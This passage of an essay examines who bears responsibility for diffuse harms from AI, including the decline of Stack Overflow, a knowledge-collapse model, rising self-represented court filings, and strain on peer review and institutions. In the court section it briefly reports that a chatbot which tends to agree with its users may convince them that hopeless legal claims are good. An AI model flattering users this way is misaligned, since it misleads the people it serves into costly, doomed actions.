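One reply from critics applies Thompson's point about the hurried officials. The engineers did not need to foresee this rumour if they should have known that a system that rewards clicks would promote some rumour. This closes the gap for familiar kinds of failure, and every incident that becomes public makes the next one more foreseeable. It also removes the advantage of not looking, since Thompson does not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

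Another reply is to hold somebody liable without proof of fault. English and American courts have long held the keeper of a tiger liable for the injuries it causes, however careful he was, and a legislature could treat the owner of an unpredictable AI system the same way. Such a rule would compensate a shopkeeper who lost trade because of the rumour. It would do much less about the town's weaker trust in its news, because no resident has lost enough to sue.

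Finally, one can accept that some harms have no duty-bearer. A failure that nobody could reasonably have anticipated may be an accident, but that explanation is much less plausible when the same kind of failure happens for the tenth time.

The gap explains fewer harms to shared goods than its prominence might suggest. The assistants that draw programmers away from the website work as their makers intended, and so do the programs that perform the junior tasks with which graduates used to start their careers.

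### "Someone else would have done it"

Unlike an individual user, a company can excuse itself by saying that if it withdrew a harmful product, most of its customers would move to rivals. Suppose that ten companies each sell an assistant to 100,000 users, and that each person's use does about 20 units of harm to other people, as in the million-user example. Each company's product then does about 2,000,000 units of harm. If one company withdraws its product and 95,000 of its customers move to rivals, the company gives up all its revenue but prevents only 5,000 × 20 = 100,000 units of harm, a twentieth of its product's total.

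Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause, and he rejects it. If it excuses one company because the others would have taken its place, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible for something that all of them did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. By that test, each person who set one of Perry's two fires caused the house to burn, and none of the ten companies is excused because the others would have taken its place.

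Rejecting the excuse shows that we may blame the company for taking part, but a conscientious director who wants to protect public knowledge will still achieve little by withdrawing alone. She could do more by supporting a rule that binds all ten companies, since none would then lose customers to a less scrupulous rival. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary. A company that adopts a voluntary measure can still lose customers to rivals that do not.

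### Blame, payment and repair

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* observes that people have mostly understood responsibility through relationships between friends, neighbours and colleagues, where one person harms another and blame follows. In such cases the person at fault is usually also the one who should pay and make repairs. When the harm is to shared goods, these roles can fall to different parties.

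Blame requires that somebody did wrong. Liability requires only a rule that connects a payer to a loss, which is why an insurer pays for a fire it did not start. A duty to repair concerns what should happen next, and it can fall on anyone able to help. The programmers who left the website are not to blame if they were free to leave. A legislature might still require the companies that profited from the site's answers to pay, and a national library might have a duty to preserve what is left.

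Keeping these questions apart also helps show where it makes sense to divide responsibility into shares. Kagan objects to using shares to decide what to do. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Crediting each with five lives would justify the unneeded fifth person in staying, even if he could instead save someone who will otherwise die. This objection doesn't apply to using shares to split a bill afterwards.

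Thompson proposes that after a failure, an organisation should appoint particular people to oversee its structure and change it, so that if it fails again everyone will know whom to hold to account. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but he admits that the two requirements conflict, because people learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. He also admits that it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by involving more people.

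Repair without blame has a drawback, however. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately named no culprits, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks the omission made its report a worse guide to reform. An investigator who does not ask who made mistakes cannot tell a bad structure from a good one that somebody ran badly. The same risk arises with AI whenever a company calls a harm systemic before anyone has examined the company's decisions.

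### Duties without a culprit

Some philosophers try to show that people can have duties about a harm that none of them individually caused. Asker describes participation accounts, including Christopher Kutz's, which hold that acting in a certain way makes a person a member of the group that brings about the harm. Membership gives her a reason to act differently, regardless of how much difference she makes. Kutz's idea of complicity rests on the intention to take part in what others are doing. It therefore suits an engineer at one of the ten companies, who knowingly works with colleagues on a product and cannot excuse herself by saying it would have shipped without her. But the programmers who drift away from the website do not intend to do anything together, and most do not know who else is leaving. Asker notes that the groups in real cases of this type are typically unstructured.

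Under the political theorist Iris Marion Young's social connection model, people whose ordinary actions contribute to a process that produces injustice share a responsibility to change it, even if they are not at fault and have no common project. One of her main examples was clothing made in sweatshops, which shoppers on the other side of the world buy without breaking any law. She did not think that such people deserve blame. Their responsibility concerns what happens next, and they can meet it only by joining with others. Users of AI assistants fit this description well, as do the companies that make them and the universities that recommend them.

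A duty shared by all may bind nobody. Thompson warns that "if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". Kagan finds a similar difficulty with group duties, since a member who learns that her group should have acted differently still does not know what she herself should do. Nobody has a claim against her in particular either, so if she does nothing, she has no one's complaint to answer.

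Young argued that responsibility is shared but not equal, because people differ in their power over the process, what they gain from it and their ability to organise. In the website case, most of the responsibility would fall on the AI companies, which have money and influence, and then on the long-standing contributors, who know one another and could agree on terms for continuing to post. The student who searches in vain would bear little. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to approach, but each company can still say that the others should go first. Thompson's remedy is to assign the task to a named person, but it is not clear which government has the authority to do that for a website with readers in a hundred countries.

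## Harm to public knowledge

The website in the earlier examples resembles Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008. Its users posted 207,204 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to data from the site's database reported by PPC Land (2026).

AI may harm public knowledge in two ways. People who get private answers from an assistant may stop contributing to shared sources such as forums and encyclopedias, and AI may fill those sources with unreliable or overly similar material. A formal model and a fairly good test on Stack Overflow support the concern about lost contributions, while the concern about unreliable or similar material rests more on theory.

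### From public answers to private ones

When a programmer asks an AI assistant a question instead of posting it on a public Q&A site, the record of the conversation belongs to the company that owns the assistant, as Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) point out in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. On this view, the knowledge still exists but has moved from a public store to a private one, where the company can use it to improve its product and competitors cannot use it.

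AI assistants can answer questions partly because their makers trained them on answers that people posted publicly. A public source of knowledge can therefore lose the visitors who maintain it because its content is so useful elsewhere. Earlier work described this "paradox of re-use" in the case of Google, whose search page shows facts from Wikipedia and so saves people a visit.

### A model of knowledge collapse

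*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), models this worry mathematically. In each period, every member of a new cohort faces a question shared by everyone, such as how a disease works, and a personal one, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. A person succeeds on a question if her estimate falls within a fixed distance of the truth. The model assumes that a good answer to the personal question has no value without a good answer to the shared one, as when a doctor observes the symptoms but does not understand the disease.

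When a person puts effort into learning, she finds out about her own case and also adds a little to what her community knows, which later cohorts inherit. Because each person's contribution is tiny, she ignores its benefit to others when she decides how hard to work. The paper's example is a software engineer who fixes a rare fault. She gains a lot from repairing her own system but very little from publishing a clear account of the repair, which would help many other people.

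The community's stock of shared knowledge, X, is a precision, meaning one divided by the variance of the error. A stock of 1 gives each person a 68% chance of getting the shared question right, and a stock of 4 gives her a 95% chance. From one cohort to the next it changes as follows:

X(next) = 1 / (S + 1 / (X + A))

Here A is what the cohort's effort adds, and S is how much the world changes between cohorts, such as through new diseases or new software. If the stock X is 1, S is 0.25 and nobody makes any effort, the next cohort inherits 0.8. The cohort would have to add a third of a unit to keep the stock at 1.

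In the model, AI gives advice only on the personal question. This advice replaces some of what a person would have learned by her own effort, so she makes less effort. Shared knowledge, by contrast, increases effort, because a doctor who understands diseases gains more from studying her patient. When effort falls, the stock of shared knowledge shrinks, which makes effort less worthwhile for the next cohort.

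The table shows where the model settles for one set of invented values. Each person starts with a precision of 1 on the personal question, and each unit of effort adds 1 to it. The cost of effort *e* is *e*²/2, a cohort's effort adds 10*e* to the shared stock, and S is 0.25. Welfare is the chance of getting both questions right, minus the cost of effort.

| Precision of AI advice | Effort (no AI = 100) | Shared question right | Personal question right | Welfare |
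|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100 | 83% | 72% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 44 | 76% | 85% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 20 | 69% | 92% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 53% | 97% | 0.52 |

Each increase in the precision of AI advice raises the success rate on the personal question and lowers it on the shared one. Welfare is highest at a precision of about 1, and at a precision of 4, people are worse off than with no AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, welfare rises and then falls as precision increases. The peak can be at zero, however, in which case any AI advice does harm in the long run.

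These are long-run values, and the losses take time to appear. Suppose an assistant with a precision of 4 reaches a community that has never had one. The first cohort inherits a full stock of knowledge and also gets excellent advice, so its welfare rises from 0.58 to 0.81. The stock then shrinks. With these values, the first six cohorts are better off than they would have been without the assistant, and every later cohort is worse off.

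Shared knowledge shrinks in the table but never disappears. In the model, it disappears only if the advice becomes perfect or people react very strongly to incentives. The strength of that reaction is the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when the return to it changes by 1%. The table uses an elasticity of 1. With imperfect advice, knowledge can disappear only if the elasticity is above 4. To see why, suppose knowledge is already scarce and the stock falls to a tenth of its size. The return to learning falls by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, while the effort needed to keep the stock steady falls by a factor of about 100. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort by a factor of 10, which leaves more than enough to maintain the stock, so it recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort by a factor of 1,000, and the stock disappears.

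Above an elasticity of 4, a community with moderately accurate AI settles at a high level of knowledge if its initial stock is above a critical level, and loses all its knowledge over time if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the critical level. Past a certain accuracy, no community can sustain the high level, and every community ends in what the paper calls knowledge collapse, however much it knew at the start. The change is abrupt, so a small improvement in the AI's advice can eliminate a large stock of knowledge.

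The model also points to two remedies. The first is to pool human knowledge more widely, which always raises welfare in the model and makes collapse less likely, but with strongly diminishing returns. If the elasticity is 5 and the community is already large, it would have to become about twelve times larger to tolerate one more unit of AI precision. The second is for a regulator to deliberately make the advice less accurate. The best policy in the paper is to withhold the advice altogether until the stock has recovered, and then permanently cap the accuracy of the advice.

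### Which results depend on the assumptions

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. Collapse requires an elasticity above 4, a strong response in which a 10% fall in the return to learning reduces effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can also hold the elasticity down, since a medical student has to complete her years of training whatever an AI system could tell her. The milder result, that accurate advice eventually lowers welfare, does not need a high elasticity, so it is harder to dismiss than collapse.

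The same critique objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. The working paper partly anticipates this by extending the model to AI systems that generate knowledge, as some do in mathematics, where software can check a proof. In that version the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. How much the objection matters depends on the field. Programming is an intermediate case, because an AI system can run code to see whether it works but cannot always tell whether it does what the user needed. The best evidence of falling contributions comes from programming, where AI may therefore be unusually able to make up for them.

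Another extension lets AI improve the pooling of human knowledge as well as the advice. The stock of public knowledge still vanishes as the advice approaches perfection, provided that pooling does not improve too quickly. The limit depends on the elasticity. With the table's value of 1, each additional unit of precision must multiply the community's pooling capacity by less than about 1.65. Nobody has established whether real systems fall below such a limit. The mechanism also requires that people add to public knowledge when they learn about their own cases. Otherwise, they could stop studying their own problems without any loss to others.

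Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, makes a different objection: nobody in the model grows old and teaches, because everyone in a cohort is identical and generations don't overlap. She argues that including such people would change the paper's results about stability. An experienced engineer who trains her juniors does add to shared knowledge, even though the training doesn't help with any current case of her own. Her teaching would slow a decline, but only as long as each generation produced enough experienced engineers.

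### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was falling long before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate AI's effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues instead compared the site with a Russian-language version of Stack Overflow, a Chinese programming forum and two sites for mathematics questions. They expected ChatGPT to affect these four sites less because it was officially unavailable in Russia and China and its free version was poor at mathematics. They counted weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023 and measured how far Stack Overflow diverged from the other four.

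Activity fell by an average of 15% relative to the comparison sites over the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and the drop reached about 25% by the end. In absolute terms, weekly posts fell from roughly 60,000 to 40,000. The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites were surely using ChatGPT too.

The study found little sign that the lost posts were mainly low-quality ones. Readers' votes on posts changed little, and contributors with up to 100 earlier posts reduced their activity by about a fifth relative to the other sites. Posts by first-time contributors fell least, by about 8%. Posts about widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had the most training data, fell more than posts about obscure ones, as one would expect if ChatGPT was replacing the site.

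Some evidence points the other way. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers Sharma and Li studied about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023, counting a question as novel if it combined topic labels that had never appeared together. After ChatGPT's release, the number of novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. People may have taken routine questions to ChatGPT and harder ones to Stack Overflow. But any such gain on Stack Overflow is now over, because in July 2026 the site received fewer questions in total than that monthly increase.

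Users asked 1,336,266 questions in 2022, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025, but the later decline is harder to attribute to AI. The comparison sites can no longer be used to estimate AI's share of it, because capable assistants later became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their estimate for that reason. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that volunteer moderators went on strike in 2023 and that the site changed its rules on AI content, so AI alone cannot explain the whole decline. Users had also long complained of hostile moderation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by newcomers, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation.

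Unfriendly moderation may well have contributed to the decline of about 39% between 2016 and 2022, but it was not new in 2023, and the strike ended that August. Neither easily explains the fall of more than 90% in the three years after 2022. AI assistants are the most plausible main cause, although how much of the fall they caused is unknown.

The count covers only questions. Anyone can still read the site's archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. So far, the public has mainly lost answers about new tools, and this loss will grow as the archive ages.

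### Readers and editors of Wikipedia

Wikipedia has lost human readers more slowly. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts it, reported about 8% fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024. The figure depends on distinguishing people from software, which is difficult. According to BestMediaInfo's *Wikipedia traffic drops 8%*, the foundation improved its bot detection and found that much of the unusually high traffic in May and June came from bots built to pass as people. According to Pew Research Center, crawlers, AI bots and other software accounted for more than 88 billion page views in 2025.

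The foundation blames AI search summaries and younger people's habit of looking for information on video platforms. Google disputes that its summaries reduce traffic. The best evidence against Google is a randomised field experiment, described by PPC Land, of 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When AI summaries appeared, clicks from the search results to other websites fell by 39.8%, and participants did not rate their experience as measurably better. The experiment covered websites in general, so it does not show how much of Wikipedia's 8% decline came from summaries.

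A person who reads Wikipedia's facts in a summary still learns them, so fewer page views are not in themselves a loss of knowledge. The harm depends on whether fewer visits lead to fewer contributions, as the Wikimedia Foundation fears. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, it warns that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content". Acemoglu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lyu and others, which found that people read and wrote fewer articles in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This supports the foundation's concern, but the study covers an early period and only some subjects.

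### Unreliable and uniform material

A store of knowledge can also get worse while it grows. Stack Overflow effectively banned posts written by ChatGPT within a week of ChatGPT's release. Posting a wrong answer that sounds confident takes almost no effort, but a volunteer has to spend time checking it. Courts and journals face the same burden.

AI systems trained on such material may repeat it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare this to making a photocopy of a photocopy. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and others, which found that models deteriorate when repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models. The danger is greatest for open-ended text, where no automatic test can separate good from bad. Developers can reduce the danger by filtering training data and mixing in human writing, so the laboratory result does not show that public knowledge is deteriorating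 in the same way.

Another worry is that everyone will come to rely on the same source. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that combine many people's information. The researchers find that specialised systems, each trained on data about a particular place or subject, reliably improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. They also find that a system that updates too quickly has no reliably good way to weight its sources. The result on global systems qualifies the remedy in the collapse model, where larger pools of knowledge are always better. That model assumes that people's independent discoveries are added up without distortion, which a general-purpose assistant may not do.

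Science provides the largest body of data on uniformity. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. A language model identified the papers that used AI, but it made some mistakes, scoring 0.875 against experts' judgments on a scale where 1 is perfect.

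According to the University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% decline in the range of topics studied and a 22% decline in engagement between scientists. Individuals gained while the field narrowed, as in the collapse model.

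The study doesn't show that chatbots caused this, because it counts any type of AI, including early machine learning (Zhao, 2026, *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*). Scientists who adopt new tools may also have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with, which would inflate the measured individual gains. A narrower range of topics is a loss only if the neglected ones were worth studying. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, argue that AI raises scientific productivity by helping researchers search through possible combinations, with returns that differ between fields such as data-rich biology and physics. If they are right, shifting effort towards the fields where the tools work best may be partly sensible, but it becomes a problem when scientists abandon important questions because the data are poor.

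### Wider access to knowledge

Any estimate of the harm has to account for what people gain from AI assistants. An assistant answers a beginner's question at once and does not close it as a duplicate, as question-and-answer sites sometimes do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite randomised trials in which language models made people faster and better at programming, professional writing and customer support. Older sources of public knowledge also served some people much better than others. Mandarin and Hindi are the second and third most spoken languages in the world, but Pew Research Center ranks their Wikipedias only eighth and 25th by all-time page views. The gap for Mandarin is partly because the Chinese government has blocked Wikipedia since 2019.

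Access to AI is unequal too. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A programmer in a place where few people use assistants gets little of the benefit, but she still loses if the open answers she depends on go out of date.

### Who lost what, and who could have prevented it

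Some losses have obvious victims. Prosus bought Stack Overflow for 1.8 billion dollars in 2021, and the site now receives almost no questions. PPC Land reports that the German publisher Bauer is closing its digital subsidiary, cutting 160 jobs, and that the company cited AI summaries as one of three pressures. Platforms that control their content may have legal remedies. For example, Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged use of its posts for training. But these losses are commercial, and compensating a publisher for them would not restore the missing answers.

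The programmer without an assistant is an unidentified victim, but a survey could in principle find many like her. The people harmed by the loss of knowledge itself are harder to find. Among people who use assistants, those with common problems have probably gained, while those who work with new or unusual tools may have lost. In the invented example above, the first six cohorts gain and later ones lose. If a cohort is one year's intake of trainee programmers, members of the seventh are already at school and can say that they would have been better off without the assistant. If a cohort is a generation, they cannot say this because of the non-identity problem.

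Few of the programmers who left had a duty to stay. The site's managers had some control over how moderators treated newcomers, and may share the blame for departures before 2022. AI companies could once have claimed that nobody foresaw the effect, but that excuse has been weak since at least 2024, when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues published their results. Companies could also argue that rivals would have answered the same questions, but that excuse would not work against a rule that required all of them to support open archives, or to publish solutions that users had agreed to share. Such a rule would also fit the collapse model, in which better pooling of human knowledge helps everyone.

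Capping the accuracy of the advice is much harder to justify to the people it would affect. In the example, capping precision at 1 instead of 4 would raise long-run welfare from 0.52 to 0.65 but lower the first cohort's welfare from 0.81 to 0.70. Everyone in that cohort could name the regulator who had made them worse off, while the people the cap protects might not have been born yet. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls the remedy politically infeasible, and this difference in who can complain is probably a large part of the reason.

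## Harm to courts, peer review and other institutions

Courts, scientific journals and volunteer software projects all depend on a limited number of people who read submissions and decide what to do with them. AI can weaken these institutions by multiplying submissions, by leading officials to accept results they cannot assess, and by taking away the routine work through which staff learn their jobs. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, but a court must deal with whatever people lawfully file.

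### A queue in which everyone behaves lawfully

Suppose a court can clear 1,000 filings a month and has always received about that many. AI then makes filings easier to write, and 1,300 arrive each month, all of them lawful and many of them perhaps justified. The backlog grows by 300 a month and reaches 3,600 after a year. A person who files at that point waits 3.6 months before the court reaches her case.

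At 1,000 filings a month, the court spends about 43 minutes on each, so one extra filing makes everyone behind it wait 43 minutes longer. If it arrives on the first day of the year, about 15,600 others join the queue behind it during the year, and their added waits total 15.6 months. No litigant would notice a 43-minute delay, but all of them notice the 3.6-month delay that has built up by the end of the year. The court has a list of the victims, but a duty-bearer is much harder to find because the people who filed had every right to do so.

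The delay also continues after the extra filings stop. If filings fall back to 1,000 a month in the second year, the court keeps pace again, but the backlog of 3,600 cases remains and each new case still waits 3.6 months. To remove the backlog within a year, the court would have to clear 1,300 cases a month. It could have cleared that many from the start, with the same staff, by spending 23% less time on each case. That would have prevented the backlog, but the court would probably have made more mistakes, and nobody could have traced a particular mistake to the extra filings.

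Other institutions have more ways to protect themselves than courts do. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, note that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting them. A magazine can also hire more editors. American federal courts cannot stop accepting new cases, and only Congress can increase the number of permanent federal judges. Congress therefore has the power to repair this harm, even if nobody did wrong in causing it.

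### What happened in American federal courts

Shah and Levy studied about 4.5 million civil cases filed in federal courts since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, roughly 11% of cases involved somebody without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all the growth came from people who chose to sue, and it was concentrated in areas such as consumer credit and civil rights, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. The share barely moved in complex fields such as patents. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a sample of 1,600 complaints, and it found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

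Shah and Levy did not find the longer waits that the queue example would suggest. Cases without lawyers ended within 180 days about as often as they had in 2015–2019. Total civil filings were 14% above their earlier average, a smaller rise than in the example. But by the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. These entries record motions, responses, orders and hearings, and they rose because there were more cases and because each case produced 38% more of them. The courts seem to have absorbed the extra activity so far, but a count of entries does not show whether judges worked longer hours or gave each document less attention.

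Complaints that look AI-written do not fare better. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints filed without a lawyer or a standard court form, and flagged those with features such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots overuse. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations than the others, 6.0 per 1,000 words against 4.4, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. More of them also ended before the defendant had answered. Only 47 flagged cases had ended in a clear judgment for one side, too few to compare win rates. Many recent cases are still pending, so the gap in dismissals may change.

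Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations. Federal judges look for plausible facts, which a chatbot that knows little about the dispute cannot supply. Easier drafting may bring in weaker cases. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users may also convince them that hopeless claims are good ones. If so, some of the people adding to the courts' backlog are also victims. About four in five flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names were new to the sample, and a federal filing costs $405 unless the court waives the fee.

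### How much of the rise AI caused

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to the same tools at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still attribute too much of the rise to AI. Filings were already rising in 2021 as household debts grew, and people who cannot pay a credit card bill cannot afford a lawyer. The largest annual increase came in 2025, when federal agencies were withdrawing from enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, had dismissed or scaled back 42 enforcement actions by that October, leaving more people to sue for themselves.

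The response also doubts the detector, because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy did not include legal text. Shah and Levy answer this well, since the detector wrongly flagged only one document in 800 checks on complaints from before ChatGPT. The economic argument is harder to dismiss. According to Cohen-Sasson, plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about a third of the recent filings are additional. But the share of complaints with visible signs of AI drafting rose by only about 10 percentage points, even in the two large case categories where the number of plaintiffs without lawyers grew most. The other additional plaintiffs may have used AI in ways that left no trace, such as asking whether they had a case, or they may have sued for reasons unrelated to AI.

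AI probably explains part of the rise in the share of plaintiffs without lawyers, which had been growing by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release and grew by about three points a year afterward. Nobody knows how large that part is, which matters if a legislature wants AI companies to pay for it.

### Reviewers and maintainers

Peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers before publication, is vulnerable because the people who write the papers also have to review them. If 10,000 authors each submit one paper to a conference and every paper needs four reviews, each author has to write four. If half the authors then adopt AI and triple their output, the conference receives 20,000 papers and each author has to write eight reviews, including those who still submit one paper. Hao and colleagues found a roughly threefold difference in output between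 scientists who use AI and those who do not, although AI may not be the whole cause. A tired reviewer may ask a chatbot to write some of the reviews. Readers who trust the conference's selection cannot tell which papers a person has checked.

Volunteer software projects face a similar problem with reports of security faults. Suppose the maintainer of a free program has ten hours a week to check reports, and each takes him half an hour. He used to receive 20 a week, four of them genuine, and he found all four. Now people using AI tools send him 60, six of them genuine. He can still check only 20, so if he cannot recognise the genuine ones in advance, he will find two on average. People report more real faults than before, but he repairs fewer. A woman whose computer is open to attack because he never read a report is a victim, though she will never learn that the report existed.

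The maintainer could refuse any report without a short program, runnable in a minute, that demonstrates the fault. This moves the work of checking back to the sender. A court cannot do the same so easily, because no program can demonstrate a grievance, and higher fees would keep out people with good claims and little money. AI may also reduce the work of checking, but a court or journal that uses it this way has to decide how far to trust it.

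### Decisions that nobody can explain

Public bodies often treat an AI system's output as advice and leave the final decision to an official. Smuha fears that officials will be hurried and ill-equipped to check the output, and if so, this safeguard helps little. Neither the official nor the applicant usually sees how others translated the law into the system and chose its training data. The official can then say that she followed the system, while its designers can say that they only supplied advice.

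In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) imagine a taxpayer who learns that she owes $100,000 in back taxes. The tax authority cannot say how its AI system arrived at the figure, but assumes that the system is unbiased and makes no errors. The authority gives her no reasons that she could contest, and nobody can predict whether it would treat a similar taxpayer the same way. They add that many legal categories, such as whether a convicted person "takes responsibility", require human judgment and cannot be reduced to statistics.

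A system that makes fewer mistakes than officials can still leave more people with wrong decisions if it doesn't give reasons they can use on appeal. Suppose officials get 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong but give written reasons, which applicants use to get half the errors corrected, leaving 40. The system gets only 50 wrong but gives no reasons, and applicants get five corrected, leaving 45. If the system's reasons were as useful as the officials', only 25 errors would remain. The example supports requiring reasons, but it would not justify banning a system that could give them.

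Some failures of this kind have many identifiable victims. Hartzog and Silbey cite a Dutch system that wrongly accused 30,000 parents on welfare of fraud. They also mention reports that Elsa, an AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration uses in parts of its approval process, invents studies. If these studies led the agency to approve a dangerous drug, the patients it harmed would be hard to identify, because some of the people who fell ill after taking it would have fallen ill anyway.

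### Work that trains nobody

People in an institution learn much of what they know by doing its routine work and taking over from one another. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI interrupts this learning whether it works well or badly, because either staff lose practice and managers value them less, or somebody has to find and correct its mistakes.

A benefits agency might have 40 experienced officers, four of whom leave every year. A recruit needs five years of simple cases to become experienced. If the agency gives all the simple cases to an AI system, recruits stop gaining that experience, and after five years only 20 experienced officers remain. Applicants may be no worse off as long as the system works. But the agency has half as many people who could notice the system failing, and training replacements would take another five years.

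Hartzog and Silbey add that institutions need cooperation, which AI can weaken by replacing contact between people. They cite a study of workers who had received "workslop", poor AI-generated material that creates more work for the recipient. About 54% of them considered the sender less creative, and 42% considered the sender less trustworthy. These opinions of colleagues are little evidence of whether the organisations performed worse. Hartzog and Silbey also call research on lost skills "nascent". The mechanism is plausible, but they offer much less evidence for it than exists for the surge in court filings.

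### Whether AI destroys institutions

From these effects Hartzog and Silbey draw a much stronger conclusion, that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", including universities, the press and the rule of law. They do not think guarantees of privacy or equality would prevent this. Careful design could in theory keep people accountable, but they expect people under pressure to save time and money to take shortcuts whatever the design. Their main example from government is the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up in 2025. They say it ignored human expertise and automated some of the roles from which officials could have resisted questionable decisions. But people chose to do this and could have dismissed the same officials without AI, so responsibility is fairly easy to assign in this case.

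In an abstract that appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the law school dean Andrew Perlman replies that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to function, when real ones often fall short. This is the disagreement over baselines again. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer usually has no help at all, and flawed advice from a chatbot may be better than nothing.

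Institutions can also adapt. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, notes that newspapers survived the switch from typesetting machines to computers, whereas a typesetters' strike against the new technology helped to close four of them. He still finds Perlman's question partly beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about the roles and habits that make an institution work, and a newspaper could lose these while producing more articles than ever. Horwitz thinks those habits were already in decline and that AI is speeding up the decline.

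Horwitz describes the dispute as one between weighing costs against benefits, as Perlman recommends, and taking precautions against a loss that might be catastrophic and irreversible. Precaution makes more sense for harms that are harder to reverse. A government can remove a backlog in a year or so by paying for more staff, but lost expertise takes at least as long to restore as it takes to train someone, and longer if nobody is left to do the training. Hartzog and Silbey's argument is therefore strongest for the loss of expertise, the harm for which they have the least evidence.

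The evidence on access is mixed too. Joshua Levy, a researcher on the court study, told MLex that more people are reaching court but that people without lawyers still very rarely win. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to a remedy, but points out that more people may win because more people sue. For example, if wins rose from 20 of 1,000 plaintiffs to 24 of 1,600, the success rate would fall from 2% to 1.5%, but four more people would have a remedy. Being heard can also matter to people who lose. But the growth does not seem to come mainly from the poorest, since the proportion of plaintiffs without lawyers who obtained a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

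### Can an institution be a victim?

The claim that AI harms the courts could mean that it harms organisations or that it harms institutions. Hartzog and Silbey use "organisations" for bodies such as a particular court or university, and "institutions" for the shared norms that guide them, such as the norm that judges give reasons. A norm can disappear, but it has no point of view and nothing can go well or badly for it. If there is a victim besides individual people, it has to be an organisation.

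The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. An example about judges shows why. Three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages, which he does if he had a valid contract and broke it. The first judge thinks both conditions are met. The second thinks the contract was valid but the builder kept it, and the third thinks he broke it but it was invalid. Each condition therefore has majority support, although two of the three judges would reject the claim. If the court has to give consistent reasons and decides each condition by majority, it will hold the builder liable even though most of its members disagree. The court's judgment therefore cannot be inferred from its members' opinions about the outcome.

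Whether a setback to an organisation matters seems to depend on what the organisation does for people. On Feinberg's definition, one might say that any group able to reach judgments and pursue aims has interests, because it can fail to achieve its aims, and that AI can therefore harm it. A price-fixing cartel is such a group, but few people would regret its collapse for the cartel's sake.

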